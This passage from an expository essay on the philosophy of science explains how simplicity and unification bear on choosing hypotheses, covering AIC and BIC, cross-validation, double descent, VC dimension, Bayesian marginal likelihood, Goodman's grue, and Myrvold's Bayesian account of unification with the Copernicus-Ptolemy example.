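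The gardener cannot draw up this table, because that requires knowing how the seedling really grows. Statistical theory can limit the damage from variance, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that judging whether a family of hypotheses contains a good one takes knowledge of the subject. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) give a medical example. Assuming that an untested drug does nothing is a useful simplification if most new drugs do nothing. Assuming that aspirin has no side effects would be equally simple, but it would make predictions worse.

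### What an extra parameter must earn

Two widely used criteria set a price for each parameter. Write L for the highest likelihood that a family of hypotheses can reach by adjusting its parameters, k for the number of parameters, n for the number of observations and ln for the natural logarithm. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are then

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

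BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Under both AIC and BIC, the family with the lowest value is preferred. An extra parameter adds 2 to AIC, so it lowers AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1. It adds ln n to BIC, so it lowers BIC only if it raises ln L by more than half of ln n, which is about 2.3 when n is 100.

| For n = 100 | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Required gain in ln L | 1 | 2.30 |
| The same gain in bits | 1.44 | 3.32 |
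| Factor by which the likelihood must rise | 2.7 | 10 |
| How often a useless parameter passes | 16% | 3% |

The last row is approximate and applies to families that differ by one parameter. BIC is the stricter criterion with eight or more observations, and it gets stricter as that number grows.

Akaike's penalty corrects for how much a model's fit overstates its success on new data. In a large sample, a fitted parameter value gives the data in hand a log-likelihood half a unit higher, on average, than the true value does, because the fitted value also fits the noise. On an equal amount of new data, the fitted value does half a unit worse than the true one. The overstatement is therefore about one unit per parameter. BIC is meant to identify the most probable family, so it approximates the marginal likelihood, the average over parameter values that appeared in the coin example. Wojtowicz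 and DeDeo list both criteria as measures of parsimony, which their scheme places in the prior. But both penalties come from the way fitting inflates the likelihood, so someone can use them without believing beforehand that simple hypotheses are more likely.

For the seedling, with the size of the measurement error known, −2 ln L is the sum of the squared misses plus a constant that cancels out. The line's AIC score is 4 + 4.8 = 8.8, and the degree-4 curve's is 10 + 0 = 10. The line's score is better by only 1.2, even though the curve forecasts week 6 badly, because AIC estimates how well a model predicts new readings from the same five weeks, where the curve does only moderately worse. It doesn't estimate how well either model extrapolates.

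Akaike's result also bears on the old philosophical question of why anyone who wants true beliefs should care about simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes earth scientists who saw little evidence that the world is simple and blamed the preference for simplicity on seventeenth-century theology. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…*, argued that the preference needs no such evidence. They distinguished a family of curves, such as all straight lines, from a single curve. A family is predictively accurate if the member that best fits one set of data tends to predict further data from the same source well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that Akaike had proved that fit and the number of parameters together give an unbiased estimate of this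 accuracy. On Forster and Sober's view, simplicity matters because data contain noise, so it would matter even in a complicated world.

By this argument, a false family of curves can predict better than a true one. Suppose the seedling's growth curves slightly, so the family of lines is false and the degree-2 family is true. The table shows that adding the squared term raises the variance by 3.5. If the curvature throws off the line's forecast for week 6 by less than about 1.9 mm (the square root of 3.5), the false family still forecasts better on average. Forster and Sober also used the argument against Bayesians. Every straight line is a degree-2 curve whose squared term is zero, so the family of lines can never be more probable than the degree-2 family that includes it. A Bayesian can reply by comparing lines only with curves whose squared term is not zero, in which case the lines can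 be more probable.

### Why a successful prediction can count for more

Under Bayes' rule, it doesn't matter when someone thought of a hypothesis. The line gives the week 6 reading the same probability whether the gardener wrote down the line before or after taking that reading. Yet people are usually more impressed by a forecast that comes true than by a formula that accommodates, or is made to fit, what everyone already knows.

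Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explained the difference by the danger of overfitting. Suppose the week 6 reading is 61 mm, and the line the gardener had already chosen misses it by 0.8 mm. A neighbour waits for the reading and then fits a degree-5 polynomial through all six points. An outsider hears only that both formulas agree with the sixth reading and that the gardener chose first. For the outsider, the gardener's success is evidence against overfitting, because an overfitted formula would probably have missed, as the degree-4 curve does by 30 mm. The neighbour's method guaranteed agreement, so that agreement is not evidence against overfitting.

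The advantage may disappear if the outsider learns that the neighbour used AIC, or can examine the data and both formulas. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggested that accommodation is a poor method only when people fail to guard against overfitting. Their account is compatible with Bayes' rule, because the outsider can learn something about how each person chose a hypothesis from whether it came before or after the data.

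An investigator can run such a test on existing data by holding out some of it, fitting each family to the rest and checking how well it predicts the part held out. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held out each time, so that each observation is held out once. With five readings, the gardener can leave out one at a time. A degree-3 polynomial fits all five readings slightly better than the line. But when fitted to weeks 2 to 5 alone, it predicts a height of −5 mm for week 1. Over the five tests, its typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) is 10.5 mm, compared with 1.7 mm for the line.

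Cross-validation doesn't require counting parameters, but it has other weaknesses. Someone who tries hundreds of formulas on the same held-out data will eventually find one that fits by luck, so the final choice should be tested on new data. The held-out data must also be independent of the rest. If the gardener had copied each reading into the notebook twice, leaving out one copy would test nothing, because the formula could be fitted to the other. Counting the resulting match as a successful prediction would be correlation neglect again.

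### Fitting everything and still predicting well

Predictions don't always keep getting worse as parameters are added, although the seedling table suggests they do. Dubova and colleagues show polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 fitted to noisy data from a degree-3 curve. Degree 3 predicts well, and degrees 1 and 20 do worse. But degree 1,000 also predicts well, although it has far more parameters than there are data points.

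This pattern is called double descent. As parameters increase, prediction error first falls, then rises, usually peaking where the family becomes just flexible enough to pass through every point, and then falls again. At the peak, only one curve in the family passes through all the points, and it may have to swing wildly to do so. With more parameters, infinitely many curves pass through them, including some that are fairly smooth between points. Those curves all fit the data perfectly, so something other than descriptiveness must determine which one is chosen. The usual reply to double descent is that the fitting procedure supplies a hidden constraint that does this.

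Suppose, for example, that a formula has to produce the number 10 as 3a + b, and the procedure picks the values of a and b with the smallest sum of squares. It will pick a = 3 and b = 1, so the first term contributes 9 and the second only 1. The first term dominates because its larger multiplier lets a smaller parameter have the same effect, even though nobody stated a preference for that term.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe the same mechanism in polynomials. They build the curves from Legendre polynomials, in which high-degree terms need larger coefficients to have the same effect. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, finds the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients if it starts from zero. It therefore uses low-degree terms for most of the pattern and high-degree terms mainly for the leftover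 noise. They then varied the strength of the bias towards low degrees and measured the error over three target curves. With fewer parameters than data points, the strength of the bias made no difference, but the number of parameters had to be chosen carefully. With more parameters than data points, almost any large number of parameters worked. The strength of the bias then began to matter, though a wide range of strengths gave good results.

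A modeller can also make the preference for simplicity explicit. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, penalises a polynomial's coefficients more heavily the higher their degree. On three test problems, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty matched or beat both a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalised degree-15 one, whatever the amount of data. In Bayesian terms, such a penalty is a prior over curves. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, likewise find no conflict between double descent and the Bayesian tendency to favour simpler hypotheses.

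It is less clear how far this explanation extends. Much of the interest in double descent comes from neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples. According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), researchers have obtained only partial results about the hidden constraint, and only for simplified networks. Wilson doubts that the constraint has to come from the fitting procedure. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew network parameters at random until they found a setting that fitted the data, and the resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. Wilson's explanation is that, among the settings that fit the data, those that also predict well vastly outnumber those that don't.

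Some researchers think that double descent results largely from how people count parameters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the second descent appears when researchers use parameter count to measure complexity, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. For several simpler methods, counting the parameters that effectively influence predictions restores the single U-shaped curve, though Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this analysis left out deep neural networks.

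Sterkenburg and colleagues have a deeper objection to the usual reply. Classical theory proves that if a family of hypotheses is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data, its success on a large sample will probably carry over to new data. This guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, because experiments have shown that they can fit even randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. The newer explanations instead appeal to the simplicity of an individual curve or network, meaning that it is smooth or has small coefficients. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking that kind of simplicity to good prediction, and they argue that calling it "simplicity" hides a substantial assumption about which hypotheses are good.

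Wilson answers that theorems about individual hypotheses have existed for decades. One of them gives an upper limit on a hypothesis's error rate on new cases, using a prior fixed before anyone sees the data. If a hypothesis makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent examples and its prior was 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (100 bits), then with 95% confidence it will be wrong on at most 6% of new cases. If its prior was 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ (1,000 bits), the limit rises to 19%. The calculation does not involve the number of parameters, and researchers have used such theorems to guarantee an error below 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters on a standard image-recognition test.

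The theorem holds for any prior, but it gives a useful limit only if a hypothesis that fits the data also has a high enough prior probability. Wilson expects this to be common, because neural networks and real-world data both tend to be compressible. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard that expectation as an assumption about the world, of a kind the classical guarantees did not need.

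## How simplicity counts in favour of a hypothesis

AIC and BIC measure simplicity by counting parameters, while Wilson measures it by how far one can compress a hypothesis. These measures can rank hypotheses differently, and a reason for valuing simplicity in one sense may not be a reason for valuing it in another.

### Components, constraints and description length

Dubova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of parsimony. A hypothesis is parsimonious by components if it posits few meaningful parts, such as causes, mechanisms or variables, and parsimonious by constraints if it can accommodate few patterns of data. The two often go together. A regression formula predicts one quantity from several others, and each added variable brings another adjustable number, so the formula can fit more patterns. But a hypothesis with many components can still be parsimonious by constraints if those components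 leave nothing to adjust. For example, quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of how light interacts with matter, posits many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions.

Dubova and colleagues list having fewer parameters among the usual ways to enforce constraints, but it doesn't always work. Sine curves of the form sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet can fit almost anything. Suppose someone takes readings at x = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and records only whether each is above or below zero. Some value of α will produce a curve that matches any pattern of results, because each reading depends on one further binary digit of α/2π, and those digits can be chosen to fit the pattern. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that this family of curves is complex in an important sense despite its single parameter.

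Learning theorists measure this kind of flexibility by the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that a family can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a page have a VC dimension of 3. A line can separate the corners of a triangle in any way, but it cannot separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The sine curves have an infinite VC dimension.

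Description length is the number of symbols needed to state a hypothesis. By this measure, the sine curve is less simple than it looks, since stating α takes about one bit for every reading that the curve fits. Description lengths also correspond to probabilities, because we can give a hypothesis that takes k bits to state a prior of 2⁻ᵏ. These priors never add up to more than 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another. Recording the data using the hypothesis then takes as many bits as the hypothesis's negative log-likelihood, so the hypothesis with the shortest total description, counting both hypothesis and data, has the best Bayesian score. Flu's score of −8 bits, for example, corresponds to six bits for naming the illness and two for recording the absences.

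Dubova and colleagues also list short descriptions among the ways to enforce constraints, but a short description doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is constrained. For example, "Every outcome is equally probable" is very short and rules nothing out.

### An explicit prior and an automatic penalty

*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) identifies two places where simplicity can enter a Bayesian calculation, the prior and the marginal likelihood. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys put it in the prior with their simplicity postulate of 1921, which gives simpler laws higher prior probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, Jeffreys later proposed a prior of 2⁻ᵏ for a law written as a differential equation, where k is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. For example, if a weight on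 a spring always accelerates towards its resting point at three times its distance from that point, the equation is y″ + 3y = 0. This has order 2, degree 1 and coefficients 1 and 3, so k is 7 and the prior is 1/128.

Knowledge of the subject can also justify such a prior. Researchers looking for the genes that affect a disease among 10,000 candidates may reasonably give higher priors to hypotheses that involve only a moderate number of those genes.

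The marginal likelihood penalises flexibility even if nobody states a preference for simplicity. The table compares a fair coin with the earlier coin of unknown bias, for which every bias is equally probable beforehand. It gives the probability of one particular sequence of ten tosses under each hypothesis.

| Heads in the sequence | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
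| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | fair, by 2.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,310 | fair, by 2.3 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,320 | fair, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/1,024 | 1/495 | unknown, by 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 | unknown, by 9.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | unknown, by 93 to 1 |

If ten tosses give eight heads, a coin with a bias of exactly 80% makes the sequence 6.9 times as probable as a fair coin does. But the hypothesis of unknown bias doesn't specify 80% in advance, so we have to average over all possible biases, which reduces the ratio to 2.1. With five heads, no bias fits better than 50%, so averaging can only make the sequence less probable than it is with a fair coin.

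The usual explanation, which *It's all in your head* (2026) traces to the physicist David MacKay, is that complicated hypotheses spread their predictions thinly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise explains that a flexible hypothesis can fit many possible datasets, so it need not give much probability to the one that occurred. This holds for the number of heads, where the unknown coin gives each of the eleven possible totals a probability of 9%, while the fair coin gives five heads 25%. It doesn't hold for whole sequences, because the fair coin spreads its probability as thinly as possible, giving all 1,024 sequences the same probability. The unknown coin gives balanced sequences less probability than the fair coin does because it gives more to lopsided ones. Parsimony by constraints is therefore different from precision as defined earlier. Wojtowicz and DeDeo even mention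 low precision as one way of understanding simplicity.

The penalty grows with the amount of data. If exactly half the tosses are heads, the data favour a fair coin by 2.7 to 1 after ten tosses, 8 to 1 after 100 and 25 to 1 after 1,000. More tosses narrow the range of biases that fit, so a larger share of the prior probability falls on biases that don't. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) states that, in general, the penalty factor for each added parameter grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations.

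The penalty also depends on how widely the parameter can vary. If the unknown bias must lie between 40% and 60%, the fair coin's lead after five heads in ten tosses shrinks from a factor of 2.7 to 1.07. The biased-coin hypothesis still has one parameter, but it is much less flexible. By the same reasoning, the marginal likelihood does not penalise quantum electrodynamics for components that nobody can adjust. Anyone who wants to penalise those components has to do so in the prior and needs a reason.

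### Paying twice for the same parameter

Polson and Sokolov note that a Bayesian can give the simpler hypothesis a higher prior, although the ratio of marginal likelihoods already favours simplicity. Using both may penalise the same complexity twice.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo's scheme makes this mistake easy because it places BIC in the prior, although BIC's penalty already approximates the effect of averaging. With ten tosses, that penalty is a factor of about 3.2. If eight tosses land heads, the unknown coin leads by 2.1 to 1 on marginal likelihood. If someone then penalises its extra parameter again by lowering its prior by a factor of 3.2, the fair coin leads by 1.5 to 1.

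A higher prior for the fair coin is legitimate if it is based on separate information, such as knowing that most coins are close to fair. One can also legitimately treat each possible bias as a separate hypothesis. The likelihood of "80% heads" then involves no averaging, and the penalty appears in the prior instead, because the prior that the whole family would have had is divided among the many possible biases.

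### Can a special case be more probable?

Karl Popper objected that the simplicity postulate contradicts the axioms of probability, because the family of straight lines cannot be more probable than the degree-2 family that contains it. Forster and Sober later gave the same argument. Popper concluded that the simpler hypothesis has the lower prior, but he recommended it as the default because it is easier to refute.

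The standard reply is to compare only families that don't overlap. Suppose the coin is either exactly fair or has some other bias, with a prior of 50% for each. After five heads in ten tosses, the probability that it is fair rises to 73% and the probability of another bias falls to 27%. The hypothesis that the coin is fair is now more probable than the rival that excludes it, although Popper was right that it can never be more probable than the claim that the coin has some bias, fair or not, which stays at 100% throughout.

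This reply works only if the hypothesis that the coin is fair starts with a probability above zero. Someone who spreads all their belief evenly over the biases from 0 to 1 gives any single value, including exactly 0.5, a probability of zero, and no number of tosses can raise it. So although the marginal likelihood penalises flexibility automatically, a simple hypothesis benefits only if someone has already given it its own prior probability.

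The same problem arises in physics. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) imagines a theory that allows every spacetime permitted by general relativity, plus a few random ones that violate Einstein's equation. General relativity is surely simpler, but it cannot be more probable, because whenever general relativity is true, the enlarged theory is true too. *Laws of Physics* (2023) departs from the standard reply by treating simplicity as a guide to which statement is a law of nature, not to truth in general. On this view, Einstein's equation is more likely to be the law, even though the enlarged theory may be more likely to be true.

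In other cases, the simpler hypothesis contains the more complex one. "She has flu" includes the case in which the colleague also has food poisoning, so it must be at least as probable as "she has flu and food poisoning". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls leaving out the second illness a "razor of silence", and contrasts it with a "razor of denial", which asserts that she has flu and no food poisoning. The axioms of probability always justify the razor of silence, but the razor of denial needs evidence, such as the fact that food poisoning is rare.

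### Simplicity depends on language

Measures of a formula's simplicity depend on how it is written. The spring's equation, y″ + 3y = 0, assumes that time is in seconds. In units of two seconds, it becomes y″ + 12y = 0. Jeffreys's k rises from 7 to 16, and the prior becomes 512 times smaller, although the law is the same.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that how simple a hypothesis seems can depend on the language used to state it. Something is "grue" if people first observe it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they don't observe it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The first seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours,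 would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before the date, and bleen otherwise", so "green" would seem more complicated to them.

*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato 2025) discusses a more general version of the trick. Any theory, however complicated, can be written as the short equation Ξ = 0 by defining Ξ suitably. For instance, the two laws A = 0 and B = 0 become one if Ξ stands for A² + B². Counting kinds of entity has the same problem, because one can always invent a kind that includes all the others.

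How simple a hypothesis is can depend on the language used to describe it, and information theory only partly solves this problem. The shortest descriptions of something in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most the length of a manual for translating between the languages, so the difference matters less as the descriptions get longer. But the manual can easily be longer than the hypotheses being compared.

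Scorzato's solution is to count a reformulation as equivalent only if it preserves what people can measure directly, and how precisely, as well as the logical content. Scorzato assumes that a direct measurement always gives a central value with an unbroken range of error around it. A thermometer may show 20 ± 1 °C, but a single direct reading is never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". If someone first observes a green emerald close to midnight on Goodman's date, with a clock that may be a minute off, the result is one continuous region in terms of colour and time (green, within a minute of midnight). In terms of grue and bleen, it splits into two separate regions, because the stone is grue if midnight had not yet come and bleen if it had.

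Someone could build a grue detector with wider error ranges, but it would be less accurate. Matching the usual accuracy would take new physical laws and new measurable quantities, which would make the theory longer. Scorzato therefore defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation among those that are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements.

This gives a reason based on measuring instruments, rather than linguistic habit, to treat "green" and "grue" differently. Scientists must still judge which quantities they can measure directly. Scorzato treats the value of conciseness as a working assumption, to be tested by whether it reproduces the theory choices that scientists broadly agree on. He does not try to show that concise theories are more likely to be true.

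VC dimension avoids part of the problem because it depends on which patterns a family of hypotheses can produce, not on how its members are written. However, it applies only to families. Sterkenburg accepts this limit and doubts that any comparably robust measure exists for single hypotheses.

### Reasons to prefer the simpler hypothesis

Believing the simpler hypothesis and adopting it as a working hypothesis are two different things to justify. The philosopher Elliott Sober denies that either has a single general justification. In his view, an appeal to parsimony is only as good as the assumptions about the subject that support it. For example, biologists infer from the wings of present-day birds that the birds' common ancestor had wings, because otherwise wings must have evolved many times. The inference is sound if wings rarely evolve, but several separate origins would be unsurprising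 if wings were easily gained and lost.

Michael Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, reviewed several more general accounts. One is that simple theories fit fewer possible observations and so gain more support from those they do fit, which is the advantage the fair coin has after five heads. Another is that complexity has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the list of increasingly complex rival hypotheses can be endless. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so they must eventually fall towards zero as complexity increases. This is correct, but the probabilities could still rise for the first thousand hypotheses before falling, so the argument cannot show that the simpler of two particular hypotheses is more probable. Huemer concluded that none of the accounts extends naturally to philosophical disputes, such as whether the mind is wholly physical.

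Sterkenburg's argument concerns accurate prediction and does not assume that the truth is simple. Suppose someone wants a rule for sorting photographs into those with and without cats, and tests candidate rules on 1,000 photographs drawn at random from the same source as future ones. With ten rules fixed in advance, standard theory gives 95% confidence that every rule's error rate in the test is within 5.5 percentage points of its true error rate. With a million rules, the margin widens to 9.4 points. For infinite families of rules, the VC dimension replaces the number of rules. Only a family with a finite VC dimension has a margin that holds for every source and shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so anyone who wants this guarantee must start with a limited family. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument because it recommends simplicity as the means to a reliable test.

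The guarantee holds whether or not the family contains a good rule. A family with only one rule would have the best guarantee but leave nothing to learn, so Sterkenburg lets knowledge of the subject limit how far to simplify. The argument also gives no advantage to rules that are simple in the everyday sense, since ten convoluted rules fixed in advance have the same 5.5-point margin as ten short ones. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had noticed this by 1978, and the philosopher Daniel Herrmann later derived a parallel guarantee for an "Anti-Occam" procedure that selects small families of complicated hypotheses.

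Sterkenburg's (2026) sequel, also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, extends the argument to an infinite sequence of families, such as polynomials of every degree. The method adds each rule's error in the test to a penalty for its family's VC dimension, and chooses the rule with the lowest total. The guarantee holds whether the best rule belongs to a simple family or a complex one, but the margin is usually wider for a complex one.

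The philosopher John Norton holds that talk of simplicity merely stands in for facts about the subject, which would make any general defence of simplicity circular. Sterkenburg replies, following the statistician Peter Grünwald, that choosing simple families of hypotheses when data are scarce is a strategy rather than a claim about the world, so it can be clever even if the world is complex. This is a good reason to order the families and penalise the later ones, but it doesn't determine the order, since someone who put an unusual family first would get a guarantee suited to that choice. Sterkenburg also concedes that no theorem rules out getting equally good guarantees without trading fit for simplicity.

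The economist Charles Manski rejects the preference for simpler hypotheses altogether. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he objects that "simplicity" is vague, and that nobody has given a serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true or shown that choosing them leads to better decisions. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dominitz and Manski apply these objections to Sterkenburg's argument. They accept that simplicity may be well defined for algorithms that differ in how much computation they need, but see no wider relevance.

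The first two objections largely don't apply to Sterkenburg, who defines simplicity by VC dimension, leaves computation aside and does not claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The third is harder to answer, because many decisions depend on cases that differ from the observed ones. Suppose 60% of people answer a survey, and half of those who answer support a policy. Support in the whole population could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. The simplest assumption is that they support the policy at the same rate as those who did, which gives exactly 50%. Sterkenburg's guarantee does not apply here, because it requires the observed and unobserved cases to come from the same source.

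Manski recommends reporting the whole range and choosing a policy that is reasonable across it. A Bayesian could instead average over the possibilities, but the result would depend entirely on the prior, because every hypothesis about the people who didn't answer gives the same probability to the answers the survey collected. Dominitz and Manski think researchers seldom have a credible basis for choosing a prior.

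## How connecting separate facts supports a hypothesis

A hypothesis that connects separate facts can gain support because the connection makes the facts more probable together. This support doesn't require an assumption about the subject or a limited aim such as reliable testing, as arguments for simplicity tend to. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century English philosopher of science, used the term "consilience of inductions" for the most impressive cases, in which a hypothesis formed to explain one class of facts turns out to explain a quite different class too. Niiniluoto (2016) links this idea to the common demand that a scientific hypothesis explain several independent phenomena as effects of one cause.

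Whewell's best-known example was Newton's law of gravity. *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* sets out part of Newton's argument. Suppose that a single force, centred on the sun, acts on all the planets and varies as some power λ of the distance. There are then two ways to find λ. One is to compare the planets. Kepler had found that the time a planet takes to go round the sun is proportional to its distance raised to the power 3/2, which implies that λ is −2. The other is to watch a single planet. The point of its orbit farthest from the sun stays almost still from one circuit to the next. Newton's results imply that if this point advances by p degrees per circuit in a nearly circular orbit, then

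λ = 1 / (1 + p/360)² − 3

so an advance of zero also gives −2.

The two answers could have disagreed. If the point of Mars's orbit farthest from the sun advanced by 10 degrees per orbit, λ would be −2.05. With that value, Saturn, which is 9.5 times as far from the sun as the earth, would take 31 years to orbit the sun rather than the actual 29. Whewell wrote that "no accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence" and thought such agreement left no doubt about the hypothesis. He was too confident, since general relativity has replaced Newton's law. But the agreement was still good evidence, and we can use probability theory to work out how strong it was.

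### Measuring the connection

Myrvold measures how much two facts tell us about each other by their informational relevance:

I(E₁, E₂) = log₂ [P(E₁, E₂) / (P(E₁) × P(E₂))]

This measure is positive if learning one fact makes the other more probable, and zero if the facts are independent. Myrvold proves that it is the only formula that meets four conditions: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it is zero for independent facts, it adds up over independent pieces of information, and it gives N bits for learning which of 2ᴺ equally probable possibilities is true.

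If we calculate I on the assumption that a hypothesis H is true, we get co-explanation. Myrvold's degree of unification, U, then subtracts the relevance that the facts already had before anyone assumed H:

U = I(E₁, E₂ | H) − I(E₁, E₂)

A hypothesis therefore gets no credit for a connection that everyone expected anyway. Myrvold's main result follows from Bayes' rule. If we measure support by how far the evidence raises the log-probability of H, then

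support from both facts = support from E₁ alone + support from E₂ alone + U

The three newspapers that copied one story about a minister show how U differs from co-explanation. The reader starts with even odds that the minister is about to resign.

| In bits | About to resign | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Co-explanation of the three reports | +2 | +6 |
| Relevance the reports already had | 3.36 | 3.36 |
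| Unification, U | −1.36 | +2.64 |

Each report alone would raise the probability of a resignation from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.68 bits. Three such gains add up to 2.03 bits, and adding U brings the total back to 0.68, the gain from a single report. U is negative even though the resignation hypothesis has positive co-explanation. If the minister is about to resign, each report is already fairly likely, so one report raises the probability of the next only from 50% to 100%. For the reader, who doesn't know whether the minister will resign, one report raises that probability from 31% to 100%.

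The subtracted term depends on the reader's initial beliefs, so two people can assign different values of U to the same hypothesis. That term cancels when they compare two hypotheses, so resignation trails by four bits on either measure. "Staying" unifies the reports better but still has less support overall. This is consistent with Myrvold's result, because each report separately counts against "staying".

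The result holds for any prior probabilities, and nobody has to add a bonus for unification, since Bayes' rule already includes it.

### Copernicus and Ptolemy

Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars and takes about 1.88 years to go all the way round. Every 2.14 years it moves backwards for a while, always when it is opposite the sun in the sky.

If the planets circle the sun, the time Mars takes to complete a circuit determines how often it seems to move backwards. Mars takes 1.88 years, so it completes 1/1.88, or 0.532, of a circuit each year, while the earth completes one. The earth therefore gains 0.468 of a circuit each year and overtakes Mars every 2.14 years. Mars seems to move backwards while the earth is passing it.

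In Ptolemy's astronomy, Mars moves round a small circle whose centre travels round the earth on a larger one. Mars seems to move backwards when its motion on the small circle opposes the motion of the centre. The speeds on the two circles are independent, so an astronomer could adjust them to produce backward motion at almost any interval. In this bare version of the system, knowing that Mars takes 1.88 years to circle the zodiac doesn't help us predict when it will turn back.

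Ptolemy's published system added to the bare version the condition that the line from the centre of Mars's small circle to Mars stays parallel to the line from the earth to the sun. With that condition, the 1.88-year period again implies the 2.14-year period. Ptolemy and later astronomers knew that the sun was somehow involved in the motion of every planet, but the system did not explain why.

Myrvold compares the three hypotheses without assigning numbers, so the numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose that, before anyone measured them, Mars's period and the interval between its backward motions each had 128 equally probable values. Suppose also that if the planets circle the sun, each period corresponds to exactly one interval, and that this hypothesis and the bare Ptolemaic one each have a prior probability of one half.

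| Hypothesis | Prior | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planets circle the sun | −1 | −14 | +7 | −8 |
| Ptolemy, bare | −1 | −14 | 0 | −15 |
| Ptolemy, with the added condition | −8 | −14 | +7 | −15 |

The added condition gives Ptolemy's system the same seven bits of co-explanation as its rival. But only one in 128 of the arrangements that the original system allows would satisfy the condition, so adding it lowers the prior by seven bits and cancels the gain. The hypothesis that the planets circle the sun implies the connection without an extra assumption, and ends up 128 times as probable as either version of Ptolemy's system.

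The same calculation applies to Jupiter and Saturn. If their numbers were similar, the three planets together would favour the sun-centred arrangement by 21 bits, or about two million to one. (The published systems had all their numbers filled in, which removes co-explanation, as it did for the coin of known bias, and shifts the same difference into the priors.)

A low enough prior could still outweigh this evidence, and Ptolemy had a reason to give a moving earth a low prior, since he thought it would leave clouds and thrown objects behind. But the evidence from Mars doesn't require the earth to move. In the system of the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe, the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, which produces the same connection. The seven bits therefore support the claim that the planets circle the sun, whether or not the earth does too.

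Myrvold's analysis also counts against Kuhn's claim, in an earlier book, that the choice between Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems was originally a matter of taste. Both full systems used more than thirty circles and were about equally accurate, so Kuhn thought Copernicus's system had only its harmony in its favor. Copernicus's supporters argued that nature is economical. His pupil Rheticus, for example, compared God to a clockmaker who leaves out every unnecessary wheel. If Myrvold is right, the timing of the planets' backward motion was itself evidence for Copernicus's system, so the choice never depended on taste or on assumptions about nature's economy.

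### Connections that hold by coincidence

The philosopher Marc Lange objected that Myrvold's measure cannot distinguish an explanation from a coincidence. Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate units, or quanta, connected several apparently unrelated phenomena. A rival hypothesis, that light does not come in quanta but by coincidence always behaves as if it did, connects them equally well. Yet Lange held that the phenomena support Einstein's hypothesis more.

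Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, replies with an example in which two reports of ten coin tosses list the same sequence of heads and tails. The reports might describe the same ten tosses, two separate series, or two separate series that happened to come out the same. The first and third hypotheses both make the second report certain given the first, so the evidence raises their probabilities by the same factor, which is 1,024 times the factor for the second hypothesis. But the third hypothesis starts out 1,024 times less probable than the second, so the two end up equally probable.

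The coincidence hypothesis about light is like the third hypothesis about the coins or Ptolemy's system with the added condition. The evidence supports it as much as it supports Einstein's hypothesis, but it was much less probable before the evidence. Lange's example is persuasive if "support" means overall credibility, and Myrvold accepts that Einstein's hypothesis was more credible. But the example is not a counterexample to a result about how much the evidence changes a hypothesis's probability.

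Lange also pointed out that joining two unrelated theories can produce a combination that counts as unifying. Myrvold and the philosopher Jonah Schupbach accept this, but think it seems wrong only to someone who has already decided that unification must be explanatory to count as evidence. The problem is also less serious than it sounds, since a hypothesis that merely states two independent facts makes both certain, and so has a U of zero.

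### Whether a common origin adds support

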